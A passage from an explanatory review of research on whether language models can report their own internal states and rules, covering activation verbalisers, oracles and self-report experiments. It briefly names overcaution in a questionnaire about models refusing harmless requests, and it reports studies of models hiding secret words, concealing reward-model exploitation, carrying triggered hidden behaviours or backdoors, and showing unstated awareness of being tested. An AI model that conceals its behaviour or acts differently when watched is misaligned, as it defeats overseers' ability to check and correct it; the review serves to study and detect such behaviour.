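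Another of Anthropic's experiments tests that reply. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name the new answer, as "mouse" had, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. Šekrst and Geld answer that the added vector may act like a new instruction, in which case the experiment does not show that the model had a belief about rewards. They are right that "belief" goes beyond the evidence. (The result was also fragile. It depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.)

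The disagreement matters most when a model may be hiding something. Anthropic used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested, and found them in more than 5% of transcripts in each of 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs became more common when researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

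Two false alarms support their caution. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. The model was presumably representing testing as the topic rather than representing itself as being tested.

### How much a reader can learn

Denamganaï measured how well descriptions help a reader tell true statements from false ones. The experiment used about 95 real conversations with each of two small models. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true statements, then false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model read the autoencoder's description and picked the statement it supported. Since the true statement might stand out even to someone with no evidence, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of a different conversation and used that score as a floor:

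*gain* = (*score* − *floor*) / (1 − *floor*)

With a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615, for example, the gain is about 12%. Reading descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B gave roughly this gain, and reading descriptions of Gemma-3-12B gave about 25%. A reader with the transcript gained 92% to 100%. The descriptions helped much more with identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. One would expect this if the descriptions identify activations without getting the details right.

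A transcript is usually available, so it is more useful to test whether descriptions reveal something the transcript does not contain. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint and again without it, to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions of the activation never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about its effect.

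Denamganaï used only one activation from each conversation, whereas Anthropic recommends looking for claims that recur. Looking for recurring claims might improve the results for true and false statements, but it is unlikely to help much with a hint that no description mentioned.

### The translator's own knowledge

A translator's correct answers can also mislead. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier translators on questions that researchers had used to show that such tools work, such as what currency a country uses. They then gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the target's prompt, but no activations. With Llama 3.1, the copy and the best translator both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the copy averaged 68% and the best translator 61%. So a translator could do well on these tests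 by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering the question itself.

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on facts about fictional people and gave it only a name. When the facts fitted the names, making the country easy to guess, the best translator named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the countries and foods were invented as well.

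In the reverse experiment, only the translator was trained on the invented facts. It now named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Guessing might explain the lower figure, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But even a guess required information about the invented countries, which appeared only in the translator's training data.

Later translators do better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on shuffled facts about 100 fictional people, then asked their oracles about those people. Accuracy was about 14% for the openly available models (about 5% without oracle training) and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Often only three to five people shared a given answer, so a guess would seldom be right. The oracles had never trained on these facts, so at least some of the correct answers must have come from the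 target models.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text, so the difference mostly reflects the fine-tuning. From this difference, an autoencoder built for the original model named the secret word for most of the models they tested. It could do so even from tokens before the user's message, when the model had not yet given any hints. The verbaliser was a copy of a model that had never learned the secret, so it could not have supplied the word from memory.

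Another test was whether the descriptions respond to arithmetic on activations. If you add the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtract the one for "man", the result should be something like the activation for "queen". In thousands of such analogies, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

### A word the oracle cannot report

It would seem sensible to train an oracle on the very model one wants to investigate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the Taboo game with five secret words, then trained an oracle on each copy. For copies trained only on the game, with instructions to give helpful hints, the results were:

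| Oracle trained on | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The failure was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model mostly missed "leaf" and found "moon", and the other oracle did the opposite. This is probably because traces of the secret word were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the right answer was, so it learned to ignore them.

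A probe could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations. Removing what the oracle had learned in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. The oracle therefore contained information that it failed to put into words, the same problem researchers had hoped to use it to detect.

### Whose knowledge is it?

When a translator recovers a secret word that only the target had learned, the information comes from the target. Like the chick sexers whose method Biederman and Shiffrar wrote down, the target still cannot state what it has learned, or at least does not. The knowledge is now explicit for anyone who reads the translator's sentence but remains tacit in the target. When a translator names an invented food that the target has never encountered, the information comes only from the translator, however confidently the translator attributes it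 to the target.

It is often hard to tell whether a description reflects the internal state being described or the verbaliser's own knowledge. Anthropic tested its autoencoder on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to conceal this. The model had learned about the biases partly from made-up documents about a study at Oxford, and the descriptions sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. But the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, had started as a copy of this model, so it had learned from the same documents and could have supplied the name itself. An investigator can still use the descriptions to find out what the model has learned, but needs other evidence to show that the model was drawing on the study when it wrote a particular answer.

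A similar problem arose in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, where subjects explained their choices with general theories that any outsider could have used. Researchers can apply a similar remedy here. They can compare the translator with one that has only the text, test the translator on facts it has never learned, and change the target network's activation to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies.

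Even a true description usually gives only the contents of one activation at one point in the text, not a rule. For 36 + 59, it might include the fact that the sum ends in 5, but not the table the model used to find that digit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot currently reveal the procedures a model carries out. Riders who steer and speakers who form plurals know tacitly how to get from one state to the next, so a translator for such skills would have to describe the steps as well as the states.

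Some information may not translate at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model could have the same difficulty.

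## Testing whether a model can state what it does

The simplest way to find out how a language model makes its decisions is to ask it. Claude's account of its own addition was wrong, but that was one answer about one task. To find out how often such accounts are right, researchers usually follow the same steps:

1. Train a model on examples of some behaviour without ever stating the rule behind it.
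2. Check on new cases that the model has learned the behaviour.
3. Ask the model, in a separate conversation, to state the rule.
4. Compare its statement with what it does.

The tester has to ask the model for the rule in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers could work out the rule from them, as an outsider could.

If the model's statement about what it does is wrong, the model may be unable to put its behavior into words. Or the experimenter may have asked about a rule the model does not use, or asked in a way that failed to bring out what it knows. Shanks and St. John raised both of these problems about tests on people.

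### Labelling strings of words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) tested models on simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". A model saw strings of five words, each labelled true or false, then labelled new strings and stated the rule. Some of the new strings were altered, for example with "parisian" in place of "paris", so that a model using a slightly different rule would label them differently. Graders also accepted an unexpected rule if it matched the model's labels on a wide range of strings, which made them less likely to mark a model wrong for not stating a rule it wasn't using.

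The researchers asked each model to state the three rules it was best at applying. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 72% of its statements right, and the older GPT-3 got 7%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled over 90% of strings correctly for ten rules. Across 200 test problems, it stated none of the rules correctly. After further training on correct explanations, it still never correctly stated seven of the ten.

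GPT-3 did somewhat better when it only had to choose between two statements of the rule. It beat chance on about half of the ten rules, and on nine after training on such questions. So it could recognise some rules that it had failed to state when asked an open question.

GPT-4's score is harder to interpret because the labelled strings were still in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have found the pattern by reading them, as anyone could. The result shows that GPT-4 could describe a rule that fitted the labels, but not that it could report how it had produced its own labels.

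### Table lookup, chess and an invented game

In February 2026, another research group published a test without this problem. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing out any reasoning, then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

One task used two tables. The first assigned a number to each of several Greek letters, and the second assigned a colour to each number. The model received two letters and had to name a colour. Suppose alpha is 7 and beta is 3, while 4 is green and 10 is red. The right answer is green, because the hidden rule is to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and memorising the tables would not help because every example had new ones. So the researchers could be fairly sure that a model which got the colours right was subtracting.

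They also invented a game called Hot Square Capture, in which each player has one piece on a four-by-four board. Pieces move one square at a time, and a player can capture the opponent's piece only when moving from a "hot" square, with the hot squares arranged in a chequerboard pattern. The other tasks were chess puzzles and sorting a list of numbers.

The models got better at all four tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models generally could not put their reasoning into words. In chess and the invented game, their explanations did not improve as their play did. The models made up rules, for example that the square between the two pieces had to be hot.

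In one variant of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them, and it often stated this rule correctly. But it had guessed addition about as often before any training. Without that control, a lucky guess would have looked like knowledge of what training had taught it. The models could also usually explain the rule for sorting, but they may have been guessing there too, because increasing order is the obvious answer and they could see the sorted list when they justified the rule.

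We can learn more from a wrong explanation in some of these tasks than in others. In the table task, the researchers asked about a step the model almost certainly used. The invented game has only 480 positions, and in most of them neither player can force a win. A model might learn good moves for many positions without representing which squares are hot, much as Reber's subjects could judge strings by familiar pairs of letters. A question about the rule would then be about information the model did not use. In chess, the long training damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about the game, so their bad explanations are weak evidence about whether they had access to their reasoning.

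The researchers also trained the models on the invented game while letting them reason in writing before each move. Both models learned to play but not to state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept saying that it did not know them. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing it down.

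### Recipes without garlic

A model may also fail to state a rule because following it gets in the way. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned by imitating about 900 recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, using olive oil for butter, for example. Another version earned rewards for leaving them out. Neither was told about the ban. Agarwal then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes:

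| Question | What the score counts | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you include? | Answers with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef typically use? | Answers with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a traditional chef use that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
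| You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Which would you not use that a chef would? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both versions learned the ban but became worse at naming it. The score of 0.48 before training cannot reflect knowledge of the ban, which did not exist yet. The untrained model was just naming common ingredients. Answers to the question about the professional chef suggest that training discouraged the model from writing the names of banned ingredients at all, whoever was supposed to be cooking. This would make it harder for the model to answer "garlic" even when that was the correct answer.

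The question was therefore a poor test of what the model had learned. A better question, such as "Would you put garlic in this?", could be answered yes or no, without the forbidden words. The scale was also too strict, since a traditional chef would not use all five ingredients in every dish. When Agarwal added 20 training examples in which the model listed the whole ban, the score on the third question stayed at 0.16 but the score on the fourth rose from 19% to 43%. The wording of the question clearly affected how much the model seemed to have learned.

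The model answered well when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish. Its answers correctly predicted whether its recipe would leave out a given ingredient 87.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time, and the best probe of the model's activations was right 83.8% of the time. Agarwal concluded that the model still had access to its constraints and failed only when it had to list them.

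That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, a list of ingredients is much of what a recipe contains, so the model may just have been doing the same task twice. A cyclist can likewise predict how they will turn left by demonstrating the turn, without explaining how they do it. Second, a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time must leave out garlic at least that often, but in this test the model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes. The accurate predictions may therefore have come from a model that had not learned the ban.

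### Words that a hint brings back

An experiment on vocabulary shows more clearly how much an open question can miss. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word that matched each one. They counted a word as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts. For "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options regardless of their order, and when told that the word began with *u*, it gave the right word in all 20 attempts.

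When a model had failed to name an English word, giving it the first letter raised its success rate by an average of 50 percentage points compared with letting it try again. A wrong letter made it do worse than trying again. Xia and colleagues could not fully rule out that the hint helped models search for any word that fitted. Even so, a model that had failed to answer an open question 21 times could sometimes still produce the word when given a hint.

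The models could reply that they knew a missing word but couldn't retrieve it, or that they did not know it. These replies did not distinguish the words the models could recognise from those they couldn't. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has some piece of knowledge should therefore try hints and lists of options rather than rely on the model's own "I don't know".

### Hidden preferences

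A stated rule is hard to score because it can be partly right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using numerical preferences. They invented characters who choose between two items of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators, and gave each character five random weights. The model saw the characters' choices but never the weights.

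Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design with openly available models, which allowed them to look inside. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Noise | Price | Capacity | Spin speed | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregor's hidden weights | 100 | −60 | 20 | −80 | 20 |
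| Weights that best explain the model's choices | 90 | −50 | 40 | −100 | 20 |
| Weights the model reports early in training | −20 | −80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Weights the model reports later | 80 | −70 | 20 | −70 | 40 |

This Gregor likes noisy machines that spin slowly. To compare two machines, he takes each difference between them as a fraction of that attribute's full range, multiplies it by the attribute's weight, and adds the results. If machine A is noisier by half the range and more expensive by a quarter, its advantage is 100 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.25 = 35, so he picks A.

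The researchers calculate two correlations. The first compares the hidden weights with the weights that best explain the model's choices, and it measures how well the model has learned to choose. The second compares the weights behind its choices with the weights it reports, and it measures how faithful the report is. Each row in the table has an average of zero, so the correlation between two rows *x* and *y* is

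*r* = (sum of *x* × *y*) / √(sum of *x*² × sum of *y*²)

For the first two rows, the correlation is 21,200/√(20,800 × 22,600), or 0.98, so the model chooses almost exactly as Gregor would. The correlation between its choices and its early report is 3,400/√(22,600 × 13,600), or 0.19. The model chooses noisy machines, but its early report describes a sensible shopper who wants a cheap, large and fairly quiet one. The correlation between its choices and its later report is 0.95.

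Atkinson and colleagues found a change of this kind in Qwen3-32B, which they trained on the choices of 100 characters:

| Training steps | Hidden weights and choices | Choices and report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's choices improved a little and its reports improved much more, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not come to match their choices. In two of them, reports and choices were negatively correlated, and the researchers could not explain why.

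This is a better test than asking for the rules of a game. The weights are random, so the model can't guess them from common sense, and its choices show which weights it is using. A report that gets three weights right and two wrong can be scored as partly correct.

However, the researchers had made the model give its numbers immediately. When they let it reason in writing first, which they tried on only one training run, its reports were fairly faithful throughout training, without the early slump. The model that seemed unable to report its preferences after 1,000 steps may have needed time to work them out, perhaps by imagining a few choices.

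The late jump may also be specific to one model. In Google's Gemma-4, either the two correlations rose together or the reports stayed poor. Again, only the larger of the two sizes tested came to give faithful reports.

### Testing for a common cause

A model's report can be faithful without being grounded, because the same training examples might teach the model to choose noisy machines and, separately, to say that Gregor likes noise.

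Atkinson and colleagues looked for a common cause inside the model. They had trained it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. When they removed the adapter a few layers at a time, they found that the faithful model's choices and reports both depended on layers five or six places earlier than the unfaithful model's did. They suspected that a preference has to be in place early enough for later layers to turn it into words. To test this, they used a smaller model that had been unfaithful when they trained adapters on all 40 of its layers. When they trained adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only the later layers did not have this effect.

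They then designed a test that does not require anyone to read the report:

1. Take the early and late versions of the model and add a small new adapter to each. Train both adapters on the same new character.
2. Keep the pairs in which both models choose well but only the one built on the late version reports faithfully. This left 32 pairs.
3. Estimate how much each part of the new adapter contributes to the model's choices, then how much it contributes to the numbers in its report.
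4. Calculate the cosine similarity between these two lists of contributions.

For example, an adapter might have just two parts, which contribute 0.8 and 0.1 to the choices. If they contribute 0.7 and 0.2 to the report, the similarity is 0.99, because the first part contributes the most to both. If they contribute 0.1 and 0.7 to the report, the similarity is only 0.26.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Contributions to the report peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choices peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models and at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

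These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching parts on and off. They ranked the parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few and gave the model the other task. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's report can come from the same place as its behaviour. But every faithful model in the comparison was built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so the difference in similarity might come from something else that changed between the two. To rule this out, the researchers compared the 100 characters within the early version alone. The characters it described more faithfully had higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, and its margin of error nearly included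 zero.

The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a score does not show whether a particular model's report is grounded. A faithful model with a low score might be giving a correct answer unconnected to its choices. A part that both tasks share may not carry the preference either, since it might do some other job that both tasks need, like the nutrients in Davies's imaginary memory. A more convincing test would alter the part that seems to hold Gregor's liking for noise and check whether his choices and his reported weight for noise change together.

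### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

The characters' preferences were random, so the models had to learn them. But most questions people want to ask a model are about tendencies it already has, and a plausible guess about those can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, covering such things as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. One evaluation recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, subject by subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then put the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The predictions had these average correlations with the model's actual behaviour:

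| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact questions in the evaluation | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the models saw the exact questions, other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own self-report did. The other models' average behaviour predicted it better still (0.53). By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a self-report to predict behaviour better than an outsider's guess, these reports showed no self-knowledge.

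Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general made one consistent difference, lowering the models' estimates for harmful behaviours by about 15 percentage points.

These questions asked for rates, but a model may have information about what makes it give in to a user without being able to state how often it does so. Blandfort and Pawar partly allowed for this by asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. When the models had only a description to go on, this more sensitive question raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22, but they still did only about as well as a general theory of AI would.

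Some of the evaluations also contained little behaviour specific to one model that self-knowledge could help predict. All the models found much the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the measurable variation on those subjects was specific to a particular model. In tests of whether a model acting as an agent keeps to a company's policies, the figure reached about 97%. A model's failure to predict its own behaviour in those tests is better evidence of a lack of self-knowledge, although the model was given only the start of what could become a long interaction.

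In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five stable traits. Contreras then collected the models' replies to 20 ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings averaged 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be due to chance.

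This shows that the descriptions were inaccurate. They were not generic, because the models described themselves quite differently from one another, and did so consistently. The inaccuracy is partly due to the form of the question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies using scenarios with four possible responses, the models ranked in an order unrelated to the one from direct statements. A model that agrees that it tends to be cautious also has no information about how cautious the other 24 are. Gregor's weights do not have this problem, because the researchers compare them only with one another.

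Still, Contreras found that checking the models' self-reports against other language models' ratings, though more convenient, would have been misleading. On how helpful and engaging the models were, their self-reports correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

### Training a model to report

Some reports improve with training. In the original experiment with characters, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 5,000 choices. They then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. Last, they asked about new characters whose preferences nobody had trained in, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices were:

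| Preferences | GPT-4o before and after | GPT-4o mini before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights learned from choices | 0.54 and 0.74 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| The model's own ideas about new characters | 0.46 and 0.71 | 0.40 and 0.70 |

The original GPT-4o had never seen the characters' choices, and when it reported weights for them, the correlation was only 0.10. For GPT-4o mini it was about zero. The fine-tuned models were therefore not guessing from common sense. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy.

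The improvement on new characters is the more useful result, because it suggests that training on known preferences can make a model better at reporting others. It is also easier to explain without introspection, because a model's ideas about which cereal Jean Valjean would like presumably come from common sense, which a second model might also use to guess them. Someone would have to check whether a different model, given the same training, could report GPT-4o's weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, since learning the choices might also have taught them what to say.

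Training models to report on their broader behaviour has been harder. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but not much better at predicting other behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, try to make models disclose behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as switching to French whenever a prompt contains a particular tag. They first subtract a model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average activation on its fine-tuning prompts. The difference should represent what the fine-tuning taught it. They then train an adapter that keeps this difference active while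 the model answers general questions about itself. The training also discourages the model from acting out the behaviour, such as by answering in French, when it should be describing it.

The test covered seven hidden behaviours and included one model without any. Each model was asked 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers named the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier adapter that had learned from many other models. In 29% of its answers, the new adapter described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% for the earlier one. That is a big improvement, but an investigator who did not already know the answer would still have to separate the true reports from many false ones.

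The scoring also covered only part of what the model had learned. For the model that switches to French, an answer counted as correct if it mentioned the switch, even if it left out the tag that triggers it. Someone investigating a hidden behaviour would badly want to know the trigger.

The adapter's reports might simply have described the training data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński made adapters for the French-switching model at five stages of its training, using the same data each time. At most 8% of the questions succeeded before the model had reliably learned to respond to the tag, and more than half did afterwards. This suggests that the reports depended on what the model had learned. But the researchers had to find the relevant activation and keep it active, so the result is closer to a translation of the model's internal state than to an unaided self-report.

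Some of the models learned more than their training data showed. One was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of question. According to an automatic grader, 420 of its 500 reports described a general tendency to say untrue things. Human raters checked a sample of such reports from this and other models, and agreed with the grader on only about 30% of them.

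### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

Models also fail in the opposite way, by correctly explaining something they cannot do reliably. A model can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and then write a verse in which the first and third lines don't rhyme. Its training text contains many definitions of rhyme schemes, so it can give a definition without using it to choose the last word of a line. Ryle's chess player, who had memorised every maxim and still played badly, had a similar problem.

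Teachers often ask students for a definition because students who can give one usually understand the idea. This isn't necessarily true of a language model, so a test should ask the model for the definition, then have it sort new examples, produce its own, and judge what it produced. Suppose a model defines rhyme correctly but writes verse that doesn't rhyme. If it rejects the verse for not rhyming, it can apply the definition when it reads but not when it writes. If it accepts the verse, it may be unable to apply the definition at all, or it may understand the definition but be unable to tell which words sound alike. The test should therefore also check whether the model can recognise rhyming words on their own.

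A similar gap appears when a model states what would change its decision. Mayne's *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* describes a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would change the result to "low risk", and the model gives a lower blood pressure. The researchers can check this answer by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

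Researchers tested seven models on three sets of invented cases. They first recorded each model's decision on every case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. When asked for any change that would alter the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. For example, if a model stopped rating a patient high risk once blood pressure fell to 110, it might suggest lowering it to 80. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one too small to alter the decision. A doctor who relied on such an answer might lower the patient's blood pressure to 130 and find that the model still rated the patient high risk.

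This question is directly about the behaviour, and the models need no special vocabulary to answer it. They did not seem to try to predict what they would do with the altered case. Telling them to consider several possible changes and work out their response to each made almost no difference.
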